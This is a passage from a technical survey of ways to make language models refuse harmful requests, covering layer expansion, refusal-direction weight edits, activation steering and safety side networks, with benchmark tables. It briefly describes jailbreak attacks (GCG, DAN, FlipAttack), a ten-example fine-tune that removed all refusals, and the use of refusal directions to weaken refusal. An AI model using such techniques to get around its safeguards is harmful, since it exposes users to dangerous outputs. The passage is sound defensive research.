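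The trade-off doesn't always hold, because the looser version learned twice as much Korean as the strict one but also kept slightly more English. Part of the strict version's loss of English must come from the new scores added at the end, since its old computation was intact. The differences of a few tenths between SCALE versions could also be noise.

Partial shielding may only delay forgetting. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented people on a model with 160 million parameters. With both ordinary fine-tuning and LLaMA Pro's method, accuracy on the people the model had already learned fell to about 15% within 200 steps. With the routed version of SCALE, where W₁₂ was trainable only in the last layer, accuracy stayed at 100% for 4,000 steps but fell to 36.9% by the end. LLaMA Pro and SCALE both used ten times the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning, which may have made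 LLaMA Pro's accuracy drop more abruptly.

### Choosing which layers to copy

Another way to soften the trade-off is to add capacity where the old abilities depend on it least. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, score each layer by skipping it and measuring how much the loss rises on a set of general questions:

importance of layer l = loss without layer l − loss of the full model

The method copies the layers with the lowest scores, usually four of them, and starts the copies with zero output, as LLaMA Pro does. In the Qwen3 models tested, the early layers mattered most for general questions, so the method mainly copied late ones.

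Zhang and colleagues then train only the copies, with a different learning rate for each part of a copy, such as its attention or MLP matrices. A part with importance score I gets 2(1 − I) times the base rate, so parts that matter more for general ability change more slowly. They recalculate the scores every 500 training steps. The table shows how each step of the method affected Qwen3-1.7B when they trained it on medical text. MedQA is a medical exam.

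| Version | MMLU | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.57 | 48.39 |
| All weights trained | 59.44 | 48.45 |
| New layers spaced evenly, as in LLaMA Pro | 59.80 | 50.43 |
| New layers copied from the least important ones | 61.56 | 49.23 |
| The same, with adjusted learning rates | 62.80 | 50.75 |

Choosing the layers by importance recovered more than half of the MMLU loss but reduced the gain in medicine. Only the combination of this choice and adjusted learning rates beat even spacing on both tests. Much of the benefit may come simply from placing the new layers late in the network. Spacing them evenly through the last 16 of the model's 28 layers gave 61.60 on MMLU, compared with 59.60 for the first 16.

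The gains can be much larger where the original model is weak. Llama-3-8B went from 35.6 to 61.8 on a Chinese medical exam, about the same as with full training, while its MMLU score barely changed. But MMLU is a favourable test of whether the method preserves old abilities, because Zhang and colleagues scored the layers partly on MMLU practice questions. They also warn that expansion alone can't fully prevent drift during long training.

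### Would the same methods work for refusal?

LLaMA Pro, *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, SCALE and ADEPT all taught models new subjects, languages or tasks. None of these studies trained a model to refuse harmful requests or measured attack success rate or over-refusal. A W₁₂ frozen at zero protects the old computation whatever the training data contain, so that protection also applies to safety training, but the studies' scores don't carry over.

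Learning Korean mostly strengthens an ability that the model already had weakly, whereas refusal has to override an answer that the old computation produces with high probability. In the strict version of SCALE, the new part would have to score the opening words of a refusal high enough to outweigh that answer, but only for harmful requests. This could be easier than learning a language, because the new part can read the old activations, and Cao and colleagues could usually distinguish harmful from harmless requests by using probes on them. No published experiment with SCALE has tested this.

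Some expansion studies do have a safety task. *UpSafe°C* (2025) copies MLPs from layers important for safety, trains the copies as safety experts, and keeps the original MLP for general use. *Safe Transformer* (2026) inserts a safety module halfway through a Llama model but also adapts the original layers to it, so training can change the old computation. *HyperSafe* (2026) avoids much of the trade-off by using a small side network that reads the frozen model's activations and scores each request for safety. Requests scored as safe go through the unmodified model, and the rest get a refusal. The old abilities therefore survive in full on every request that the side network classifies as safe, and the main drawback is that it can misclassify requests.

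**A model can lose its existing refusals while keeping its knowledge**, so good scores on general tests don't show that the refusals have survived. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. The model had refused every harmful request in their test, and after this fine-tuning it refused none. Ten examples of refusal brought its refusal rate back to about 99%.

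Zheng and colleagues also found that freezing the bottom layers during later training reduces forgetting. When they trained a model on one task after another, freezing raised accuracy from 11% to 44%, while the other techniques they tried that don't store old data reached at most 22%. They report that freezing was also effective for safety training. But in SCALE's Korean experiment, freezing the bottom three layers retained no more English than ordinary fine-tuning. How much freezing helps may depend on which ability needs protecting.

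The same is likely true of where to add new layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traces refusal mainly to MLPs in the middle of the network, while ADEPT chooses layers by their effect on general questions and usually picks ones near the end. To keep a model's refusals, a developer would need to score the layers on harmful requests paired with refusals, as well as on general questions.

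## Can editing existing weights make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably?

Several recent methods edit a model's existing weights to make it refuse more often, without running gradient descent on the model. Most of them use the refusal direction, which they have to estimate first.

### Estimating the refusal direction

Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, usually near the end of the request, then average each set and subtract:

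r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its length gives a direction. Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) selects the candidate that most strongly controls refusal when added to or removed from the activations.

Estimating r takes little data and compute. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) used 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used about 6,000 prompts, which took one or two minutes on a single graphics card for models with one or two billion parameters. But r captures every average difference between the harmful and harmless requests, including topic and phrasing, so the choice of requests affects the result.

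### Strengthening the direction in every layer

Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), the method of Abu Shairah and colleagues, edits every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, α sets the strength of the edit, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄·x)ŝ to the original output Wx. Since w̄·x is the average of the coordinates of Wx, the size of the added term doesn't directly depend on how far Wx already points towards refusal.

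Han and Takahashi use a projection, which does depend on this:

W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

Here v is the refusal direction. The edit multiplies the output's component along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a matrix outputs (1, 6) for a typical harmful request and (4, 2) for a typical harmless one. The harmful output minus the harmless one is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (−0.6, 0.8). With a strength of 0.1, ROSI adds 0.35 along this direction for the harmful request and 0.30 for the harmless one, because the outputs' coordinates average 3.5 and 3. Using each output's projection onto the direction instead adds 0.42 for the harmful request and −0.08 for the harmless one. In this example the projection separates the two requests much better, though real activations overlap far more.

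Abu Shairah and colleagues tested ROSI on nine chat models, using 550 harmful requests, 512 ordinary instructions and several sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The table gives percentages before and after the edit, with WildJailbreak as the example jailbreak set.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary instructions followed | WildJailbreak attack success | MMLU |
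|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 42.3 → 8.2 | 38.1 → 38.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 3.5 → 0.1 | 46.3 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 68.0 → 67.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 | 46.0 → 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 45.8 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.5 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 98.6 | 93.7 → 61.5 | 65.4 → 65.0 |
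| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 81.2 → 43.9 | 78.8 → 78.9 |
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 61.6 → 61.1 |

Most of these models already refused nearly every direct request, so the jailbreaks are the more informative test. ROSI made every model more resistant to them, but more than a third still succeeded against each of the four Qwen models and Yi. The models' abilities barely changed. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points, and the largest loss on any of the six benchmarks was the smallest Qwen model's 4.4-point drop on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

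That small Qwen model also shows why over-refusal matters. The edit raised its refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points on harmful requests and 7.2 points on ordinary ones. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the edited model would refuse about 9 more harmful requests and about 713 more harmless ones than the original.

### When there is little refusal to strengthen

ROSI amplifies safety behavior that a model already has, so it can backfire on models that have little. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried it on four Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. With a direction estimated in the usual way, three of the four refused harmful requests less often than before. The 24-billion-parameter version's refusal rate fell from 64.4% to 47.8%.

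The team then added an instruction to reject harmful requests while recording the activations, which gave them a usable direction. They removed the instruction after the edit. The same model now refused 92.0% of harmful requests, and the smallest model's refusal rate rose from 23.5% to 46.0%. The eight-billion-parameter model refused all 550 direct requests, but 82.3% of jailbreaks in a set called DAN still worked on it, compared with 90.3% before the edit.

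Weight editing has a similar limit across languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) identifies the MLP neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests in English and multiplies their activations. This made harmful answers rarer in other languages too, but by very different amounts. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to languages whose safety neurons overlap little with the English ones, where larger activations only strengthen a pattern that was already wrong.

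They therefore computed an edit that maps the activations for harmful requests in other languages onto the English pattern. On Qwen2.5-3B, the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts fell from 157 to 112 in Bengali and from 100 to 41 in Hebrew. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, unsafe answers in Hebrew rose from 109 to 115.

### Changing which neurons switch on

*Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trains a linear probe instead of taking a difference between averages. The probe uses a text's activations, averaged over all its tokens, to predict whether the text shows an unwanted behaviour, such as toxicity. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time for toxicity and 96% for answers to jailbreaks.

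They then edit the gate matrix of the MLPs, in which each row controls how active one neuron is. They pick the rows that point most nearly *opposite* to the probe for the unwanted behaviour, because those neurons tend to be inactive while the model produces it. To each chosen row v they add a multiple of the probe p. For an input x, the signal that switches the neuron on becomes

(v + αp)·x = v·x + α(p·x)

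If x looks toxic, p·x is large and the neuron becomes more active, which should move the stream away from toxicity. If x is at right angles to p, nothing changes. The average activations for maths problems were nearly at right angles to the toxicity probe (cosine similarity 0.02).

In Llama-2-7B, the method changed 16,384 of the 352,256 gate rows, which amounts to about 1% of all the model's weights. The table shows how the method and training each scored on two toxicity tests. Ability is the average score on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU.

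| Version of Llama-2-7B | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | ToxiGen (lower is better) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 34.4 | 86.7 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 |
| Model Surgery | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 |

DPO is a fairer comparison for Model Surgery than fine-tuning is, because Wang and colleagues found mislabelled toxic examples in their fine-tuning data. Model Surgery reduced toxicity more than DPO did, but it also reduced the model's abilities slightly more. It took half an hour on one graphics card, while DPO took almost seven hours.

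However, a low toxicity score doesn't mean this Llama would refuse a request for help with a cyberattack, because it had no chat training and only continued text. The chat version gives more direct evidence about refusal. Editing raised its refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 64.6% to 77.4% and lowered its average ability score from 38.5 to 37.5. LoRA fine-tuning raised the refusal rate to 73.7%, with about the same loss of ability.

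The choice of rows and the probe both matter. Adding the probe to random rows left the ToxiGen score at 74.5, and adding a random vector to the chosen rows left it at 76.9. The edit had a weaker effect on ToxiGen in a larger model, Llama-2-70B, where the score fell only from 84.2 to 67.7.

### One patch for many fine-tuned models

Companies often download a fine-tuned model without knowing how its developer trained it. Han and Takahashi estimate the refusal direction once, in the official chat model, and apply the resulting patch to any fine-tuned version of the same model. They store the patch as a small adapter in LoRA format, so a user can remove it.

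They tested the patch on public versions of two small models, using 15 benchmarks grouped into four scores. Higher is better for all four scores, including the one for harmless requests, where a low score means the model refuses many of them.

| Model | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, official chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
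| Eight other public versions, average | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| The same eight, patched | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, official chat model | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| Four fine-tuned versions, average | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
| The same four, patched | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| The same four, stronger patch | 77.0 | 86.8 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The Llama versions had lost 4.9 points of safety on average, and the patch added about 8.5, which took their score above the official model's. Qwen's safety score hadn't fallen after fine-tuning. Its fine-tuned versions had mainly become worse at accepting harmless requests, and the patch slightly increased this problem.

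The side effects on Qwen depend heavily on how the patch is built. The milder patch uses a separate direction for each layer and a strength of λ = 0.2. The stronger one uses a single direction throughout the model with λ = 1, and it made the Qwen models refuse about 95% of the harmless requests in the tests. The two patches differ in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show whether the choice of direction or the strength mattered more. Side effects also appeared on versions of a larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen, where the layer-by-layer patch with λ = 0.4 raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the harmless-request score by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5.

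Changing the harmless prompts used to estimate the direction can also help. In one fine-tuned Qwen model, the original patch lowered the harmless-request score by 4.2 points. When Han and Takahashi replaced the benchmark questions in the harmless set with everyday instructions, the patch raised that score by 4.5 points instead, but the safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6.

Three of the eight Llama versions came out worse overall after patching, which the averages don't show. The safety figures are also rough, because the three AI judges that labelled the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. If only one judge were used, the safety gain in the small models could become a loss. The general ability score is not very informative for the small Llamas, which had almost no ability to lose on these tests.

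Another method, RESTA, adds the weight difference between a safe model and a deliberately unsafe one. On the same Llama versions, it raised the safety score by 5.9 points and the harmless-request score by 1.6, while the patch lowered the harmless-request score by 2.1. The two methods tied on the average of all four scores.

Anyone can also use these directions to weaken refusal, and Han and Takahashi recommend a misuse review before publishing patches of this kind.

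### Moving refusal into medical, legal and financial models

Chhabra and colleagues also take the direction from the original chat model, but they try to limit the edit to harmful requests. Their method, SPECTRA, runs harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and finds the few directions in which the outputs of a matrix W are largest. If Π is the projector onto those directions and r is the original model's refusal direction, the edit is

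W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

An output h = Wx then becomes h + α(r·Πh)r. The push along r is strong if the part of h in the harmful-request directions has a large component along r, and weak otherwise.

Π comes from harmful requests alone, so the formula doesn't guarantee that harmless requests stay out of those directions. Chhabra and colleagues therefore measured the push for both kinds of request in a medical version of Llama-2-7B. It was much stronger for harmful requests at the last token of the prompt, but almost the same for both at the fifth token from the end.

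The table shows attack success rates on five public models before and after the edit. The GCG attack uses a model's gradients to search for a string of text that makes the model comply. The last column covers harmful requests from each model's own field.

| Model | GCG attack | Requests in its field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
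| Llama-2-7B, finance | 62 → 47 | 8.45 → 7.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B, medicine | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The Gemma models improved a lot, but the financial Llama hardly improved on requests in its own field, and two of the other attacks worked as often as before. Most ability scores changed by a few points, up or down. The largest drop was from 91 to 86 on BoolQ, in the financial Gemma. The team tuned the strength and the number of protected directions for each model, so a developer couldn't simply reuse one setting.

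The edit uses the original model's direction, which worked better in the medical Llama than the fine-tuned model's own. A simpler version of the edit, without Π, cut GCG's success from 31% to 4% with the original direction but only to 25% with the fine-tuned model's. Both directions had lost about a quarter of their signal during fine-tuning, but the push along the original direction was far more selective for harmful requests at the last token.

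The measurements also show that the edited layer was receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers. Changes to its own weights caused almost none of the loss, so the edit compensates for damage elsewhere in the model.

### Why a null-space edit at one layer did almost nothing

Editing one MLP with AlphaEdit, a method designed to change individual facts, barely changed how often the chat version of Llama-2-7B refused jailbreaks. In *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the average refusal rate on two kinds of jailbreak went from 49.9% to 50.3%. The edit changed the output matrix of an MLP about a third of the way through the model. It aimed to make harmful requests produce the MLP outputs seen during refusals, and used null-space projection to preserve the outputs for ordinary instructions.

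Sun and colleagues blame both the constraint and the location of the edit. The projector may have removed nearly all of the edit, as in the small worked network. Refusal also depends on many layers, and on attention as well as MLPs. Their own most successful edits mainly changed a small number of attention heads in the later layers, none of which AlphaEdit changed.

The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but the multilingual edit by Liang and colleagues suggests that the null-space idea alone is not the cause. That edit penalises changes to harmless activations without forbidding them, and it targets neurons that already respond to harmful requests. It substantially reduced unsafe answers in most of the languages tested. AlphaSteer applies a null-space constraint to a component added to the model and leaves the existing weights unchanged.

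Steer2Edit spreads small edits across the whole model. It treats every attention head and every MLP neuron as a separate component with its own output matrix W. It scores each one by how closely its average output lines up with the refusal direction v for that layer:

g = cos(v, Wμ)

where μ is the component's average input. The edit has the same form as the projection used by Han and Takahashi, apart from its scale, but each component gets its own strength:

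λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a))

The settings ρ and a control the size of the edits and how many components are edited. With ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.8, any component with a score g between −0.16 and 0.16 is unchanged. A head with g = 0.36 gets an edit strength of 5, so it pushes harder towards refusal. A head with g = −0.20 gets a strength of −1, which weakens or reverses its push against refusal.

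The edit worked much better when Sun and colleagues left most components unchanged. When they spread it over all components, the Llama model almost never refused a jailbreak and lost most of its other abilities, as measured by its average score on maths, programming and common-sense questions.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 |
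| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 |

The two Llama models lost a lot of ability when they were edited to refuse more. The larger one's score on GSM8K fell from 48.3 to 26.9. Qwen lost almost none, so the size of the loss seems to depend more on the model than on the method. The search for the best settings ranked them by refusal rate, so milder settings might have kept more of the Llama models' ability.

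### How many harmless requests do the edited models refuse?

Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal on about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The original Llama-2-7B refused 60.1% of them, and the model edited with Steer2Edit refused 66.4%. Adding the refusal direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing any weights, gave a similar rate of 65.8% but stopped only 60.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 88.1% for Steer2Edit. The edit therefore did more than make the model refuse everything more often.

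Chhabra and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 everyday instructions, using their five medical, legal and financial models. Refusals rose by an average of 0.2 points with SPECTRA, 7.5 with ROSI and 20.1 with Steer2Edit.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that ROSI slightly increased the number of ordinary instructions Llama-2-7B followed, while Chhabra and colleagues found 7 to 10 points more refusals in models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. Steer2Edit also increased refusals less on prompts chosen to provoke over-refusal than on everyday prompts. The studies used different models and judges, and Chhabra and colleagues tuned their own method, SPECTRA, for each model, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

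Everyday instructions are also an easy test, because few of them resemble a harmful request. Han and Takahashi's harmless-request score includes prompts written to look suspicious, and the unedited official Qwen3-1.7B scored only 46.4 out of 100 on it.

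## Can added components act only on harmful requests?

Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations on every request stops nearly all jailbreaks, but it also makes the model much less useful. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) tested this on three chat models. Llama-3.1-8B refused every jailbreak in the test, but it answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Gemma-2-9B no longer solved any maths problems.

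The obvious remedy is to compare each request's activations with a stored vector and add the refusal direction only when the comparison suggests harm. Sheng and colleagues tested one such method, CAST, on the same models. All three scored 0% on both maths tests because CAST classified most maths questions as harmful. Later designs try to separate harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably.

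### A linear map that gives almost zero on harmless requests

AlphaSteer uses a matrix instead of a switch. At some of the model's middle layers, it changes the activation h to

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ sets the strength. All the original weights stay frozen. The matrix Δ should give roughly zero for harmless requests and roughly the refusal direction r for harmful ones. (Here r is the average difference between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered.)

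Null-space projection limits the effect of Δ on harmless requests. Sheng and colleagues write Δ as Δ̃P, where P is a projector built from the model's activations on about 14,000 harmless requests. P keeps the 60% of directions in which these activations are smallest and removes the rest.

They then fit Δ̃ to 2,000 harmful requests. If the columns of H are the activations for these requests and R is r repeated 2,000 times, the best Δ̃ minimises

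‖Δ̃PH − R‖² + β‖Δ̃P‖²

The second term keeps the matrix small, to limit overfitting. This is a least-squares problem, so the solution has a formula:

Δ̃ = RHᵀP(PHHᵀP + βP)⁺

where ⁺ means the pseudoinverse. Fitting the method took 90 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, against 20 minutes for fine-tuning the model to refuse on the same amount of data.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and harmless ones vary mainly along the first. P then keeps only the second coordinate. If the one harmful example is (3, 2) and β = 0, the formula gives Δh = 0.5h₂r, where h₂ is the second coordinate of h. This adds exactly r to the harmful example and nothing to a harmless activation of (5, 0). It still adds 0.2r to a harmless activation of (5, 0.4), because P removes only the first coordinate.

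The table shows percentages for the original model, the model with r added to every request, and the model with AlphaSteer.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 / 100.0 / 91.9 | 92.4 / 4.0 / 91.2 | 81 / 65 / 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 / 100.0 / 97.3 | 97.2 / 71.6 / 95.6 | 96 / 1 / 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 / 99.4 / 98.2 | 82.0 / 6.0 / 79.2 | 79 / 0 / 79 |

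AlphaSteer kept most of the protection and nearly all of the ability. Its fitting data contained none of the seven jailbreak types in the test. Fine-tuning Llama to refuse on the same amount of data stopped only 68.6% of the jailbreaks. It also lowered the average score on four tests of harmless use from 67.1 to 56.9, while AlphaSteer's average was 67.3. Each maths score comes from only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

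**How well the model keeps its behaviour on harmless requests depends on the data used to compute P.** In Llama, P protects 1,638 of 4,096 directions, and 96% to 99% of the squared length of activations from new harmless requests lay in those directions. When Sheng and colleagues used 3,000 harmless requests instead of 14,000, the average score on the harmless tests fell from 67.3 to 52.9. Leaving out the maths examples had little effect on maths scores, with Llama's GSM8K score unchanged and Qwen's falling from 95 to 91. P is also computed only from activations at the last token of each request, so the constraint doesn't directly cover the tokens of the answer.

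The strength λ needs careful tuning too. Against one version of FlipAttack, which reorders parts of a request's text, Llama refused 2% of attempts at λ = 0.4 and 99% at λ = 0.5.

### A less favourable comparison

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, found that AlphaSteer weakened models' abilities more than their own method, DSAS, did for the same reduction in toxic text. The difference was largest on Qwen2.5-7B.

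DSAS puts a gate on an existing steering method. For each token's activation t, a logistic regression gives a number between 0 and 1:

g(t) = sigmoid(θ·t + b)

The new activation is (1 − g)t + gT(t), where t is the original activation and T(t) is the fully steered version. The regression learns to separate unwanted text from neutral text, so g should be small on harmless tokens. But g never reaches exactly zero, so activations on harmless tokens are again preserved only approximately.

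To compare methods at one setting, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. The table gives the remaining toxicity in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| The same direction added to every input | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
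| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| The same direction, gated by DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

On two of the three models, AlphaSteer did worse than adding one direction to every input, the crude method it should improve on. However, the training sets had only 32 sentences each. AlphaSteer fits a full matrix at each layer, each with almost 13 million entries in Qwen2.5-7B, and a few dozen harmless sentences can be used to find only a few dozen of the directions that need protecting. The comparison is good evidence that AlphaSteer needs a lot of data, but weak evidence about refusing jailbreaks with 14,000 harmless examples, because the task was to continue text without toxicity.

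CAST also did much better here, keeping all of Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score and leaving less toxicity than AlphaSteer. The rankings of these methods evidently depend a lot on the task and on who sets up the comparison.

### Safety experts behind a router

*UpSafe°C* trains its new parts by gradient descent. Its team first looks for the three layers where a linear probe best separates harmful from harmless requests, which in Llama-3.1-8B are layers 13, 17 and 18. In each of them they keep the original MLP, E₀, and add three copies of it, E₁ to E₃, as safety experts. A small router matrix gives the four MLPs scores S₀ to S₃ for every token. The layer then outputs a weighted average of the two with the highest scores:

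output = (SᵢEᵢ(h) + SⱼEⱼ(h)) / (Sᵢ + Sⱼ)

Before training, all four MLPs are identical, so the change is function-preserving at first.

Training has two stages. In the first, the team trains the copies and the router on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers, and blocks E₀ so that the router can't choose it. The loss is

L₁ = L_text + 0.01 · 3(f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃)

L_text is the usual next-token loss, fᵢ is the share of routing choices that go to expert i, and pᵢ is that expert's average score. The second term pushes the router to spread its choices among the three experts.

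In the second stage, the team freezes all the MLPs and trains only the router, on the same harmful requests plus 915 harmless ones:

L₂ = L_text − 0.1 Σ [y log(S₁ + S₂ + S₃) + (1 − y) log S₀]

Here y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The added term rewards the router for sending harmful requests to the safety experts and harmless ones to the original MLP.

After training, the model is not guaranteed to produce its original output on harmless requests. The router always picks two of the four MLPs, and only one of the four is the original, so at least one safety expert contributes to every token. Its weight can be tiny, but the formula doesn't make it zero.

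The results below are for the original model, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same data, and *UpSafe°C*. Ability is an average of MMLU, maths and programming scores.

| Model | Safe answers on WildJailbreak | XSTest questions answered | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 / 77.6 / 90.8 | 93.6 / 90.8 / 94.0 | 60.2 / 53.1 / 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 / 62.0 / 72.4 | 96.4 / 80.0 / 82.0 | 60.4 / 58.7 / 61.0 |
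| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.6 / 70.8 / 80.8 | 96.8 / 90.4 / 90.8 | 65.3 / 63.3 / 64.2 |

Llama became safer with almost no measured downside, but Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the harmless XSTest questions rose from about 4% to 18%. Three reasoning models also answered fewer of these questions, by 7 to 12 percentage points. The safety scoring was lenient, because the AI judge rated harm from 1 to 5 and the team counted every answer below 5 as safe.

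The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because in Llama LoRA trained 21 million parameters and *UpSafe°C* trained 1.59 billion. A fairer control uses the same experts and router but trains them together in a single stage. This control scored 11 to 17 points lower on WildJailbreak across the three models in the table, so the two-stage training seems to help. The new experts make Llama 19.8% larger and increase its computation by 7.3%.

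A user can also adjust the router while the model runs, through a "safety temperature" τ between 0 and 1. If R is the router's raw output, the scores become

S = softmax((R + b) / T)

with b₀ = (0.5 − τ)C for the original MLP, bᵢ = (τ − 0.5)C/3 for each safety expert, and T = 1.5^(1−|2τ−1|) − 1 + δ. C is a constant and δ is a very small number. At τ = 0.5 the bias b is zero and T is about 0.5, which allows the MLPs to share the work. Near 0 or 1, T is tiny, so nearly all the weight goes to whichever side the biased scores favour. The team treats τ = 0 as the original model.

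Raising τ made the models refuse more, but it hardly affected their knowledge. Llama's MMLU score was 71.2 both originally and at τ = 0.5, and 70.9 at τ = 1, where the safety experts should be handling almost everything. This suggests the router isn't the main reason the model keeps its general ability. Training only three layers, starting from copies of the original MLPs, may be enough to preserve it. The router probably has more effect on which requests the model refuses.

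### A side network that reads the model

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) runs a much smaller network beside the frozen original model. The smaller network takes the original model's activations at every layer as input but doesn't change them.

The side network can serve as a detector. The table gives its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the AUC for detecting false statements in summaries.

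| Detector for Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | False summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, 25 million parameters | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe on Qwen's activations | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Side network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate model, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The side network adds less than 1% to the computation, while a separate model of Qwen's size doubles it. For harmful requests, though, the side network beats a simple linear probe by only 0.03. With Mistral and Gemma models, the full-sized separate detector was slightly better than the side network.

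A side network can also help write the answer. It produces its own scores for the next token, z_side, which Krishna and colleagues mix with the original model's scores:

probabilities = softmax(λz_base + (1 − λ)z_side)

They then combine the two uses. If the detector labels a request safe, λ is 1 and the output is exactly the original model's. Otherwise, λ is 0 and the safety adapter generates the answer.

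They tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training, using two kinds of adapter. One was a small side network, and the other was a copy of Zephyr's last two layers with LoRA added. They trained both with DPO on human preference data. In the table, MT-Bench measures conversation quality, StrongREJECT measures harm from 0 to 1, and the last column is a safety score on JailbreakBench.

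| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA on the whole model | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Detector and copied layers | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |
| Detector and side network | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |

Both versions with a detector kept more ability than LoRA. Requests that the detector labels safe get the original model's output, so the remaining MMLU losses must come from questions it wrongly flagged. The copied layers lost less than the side network, probably because they still answer those questions much as Zephyr would.

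The side network's excellent safety scores call for some caution, because the 0.04 score may partly reflect bad writing. StrongREJECT gives low harm scores to useless answers as well as to refusals, and without the detector, the side network's writing deteriorated quickly as λ approached 0. The side network added less than 2% to computation, and the copied layers added less than 8%.

### A new side network for each fine-tuned model

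Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, so a component fitted to the original may work less well on later versions. *HyperSafe* generates a new side network for each fine-tuned version, using a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another network).

To train it, the team fine-tuned a chat model separately on 22 ordinary datasets, and trained a side network for each resulting model to tell harmful requests from safe ones. They also computed a "fingerprint" of each model by averaging its last-token activations at every layer l over N calibration requests:

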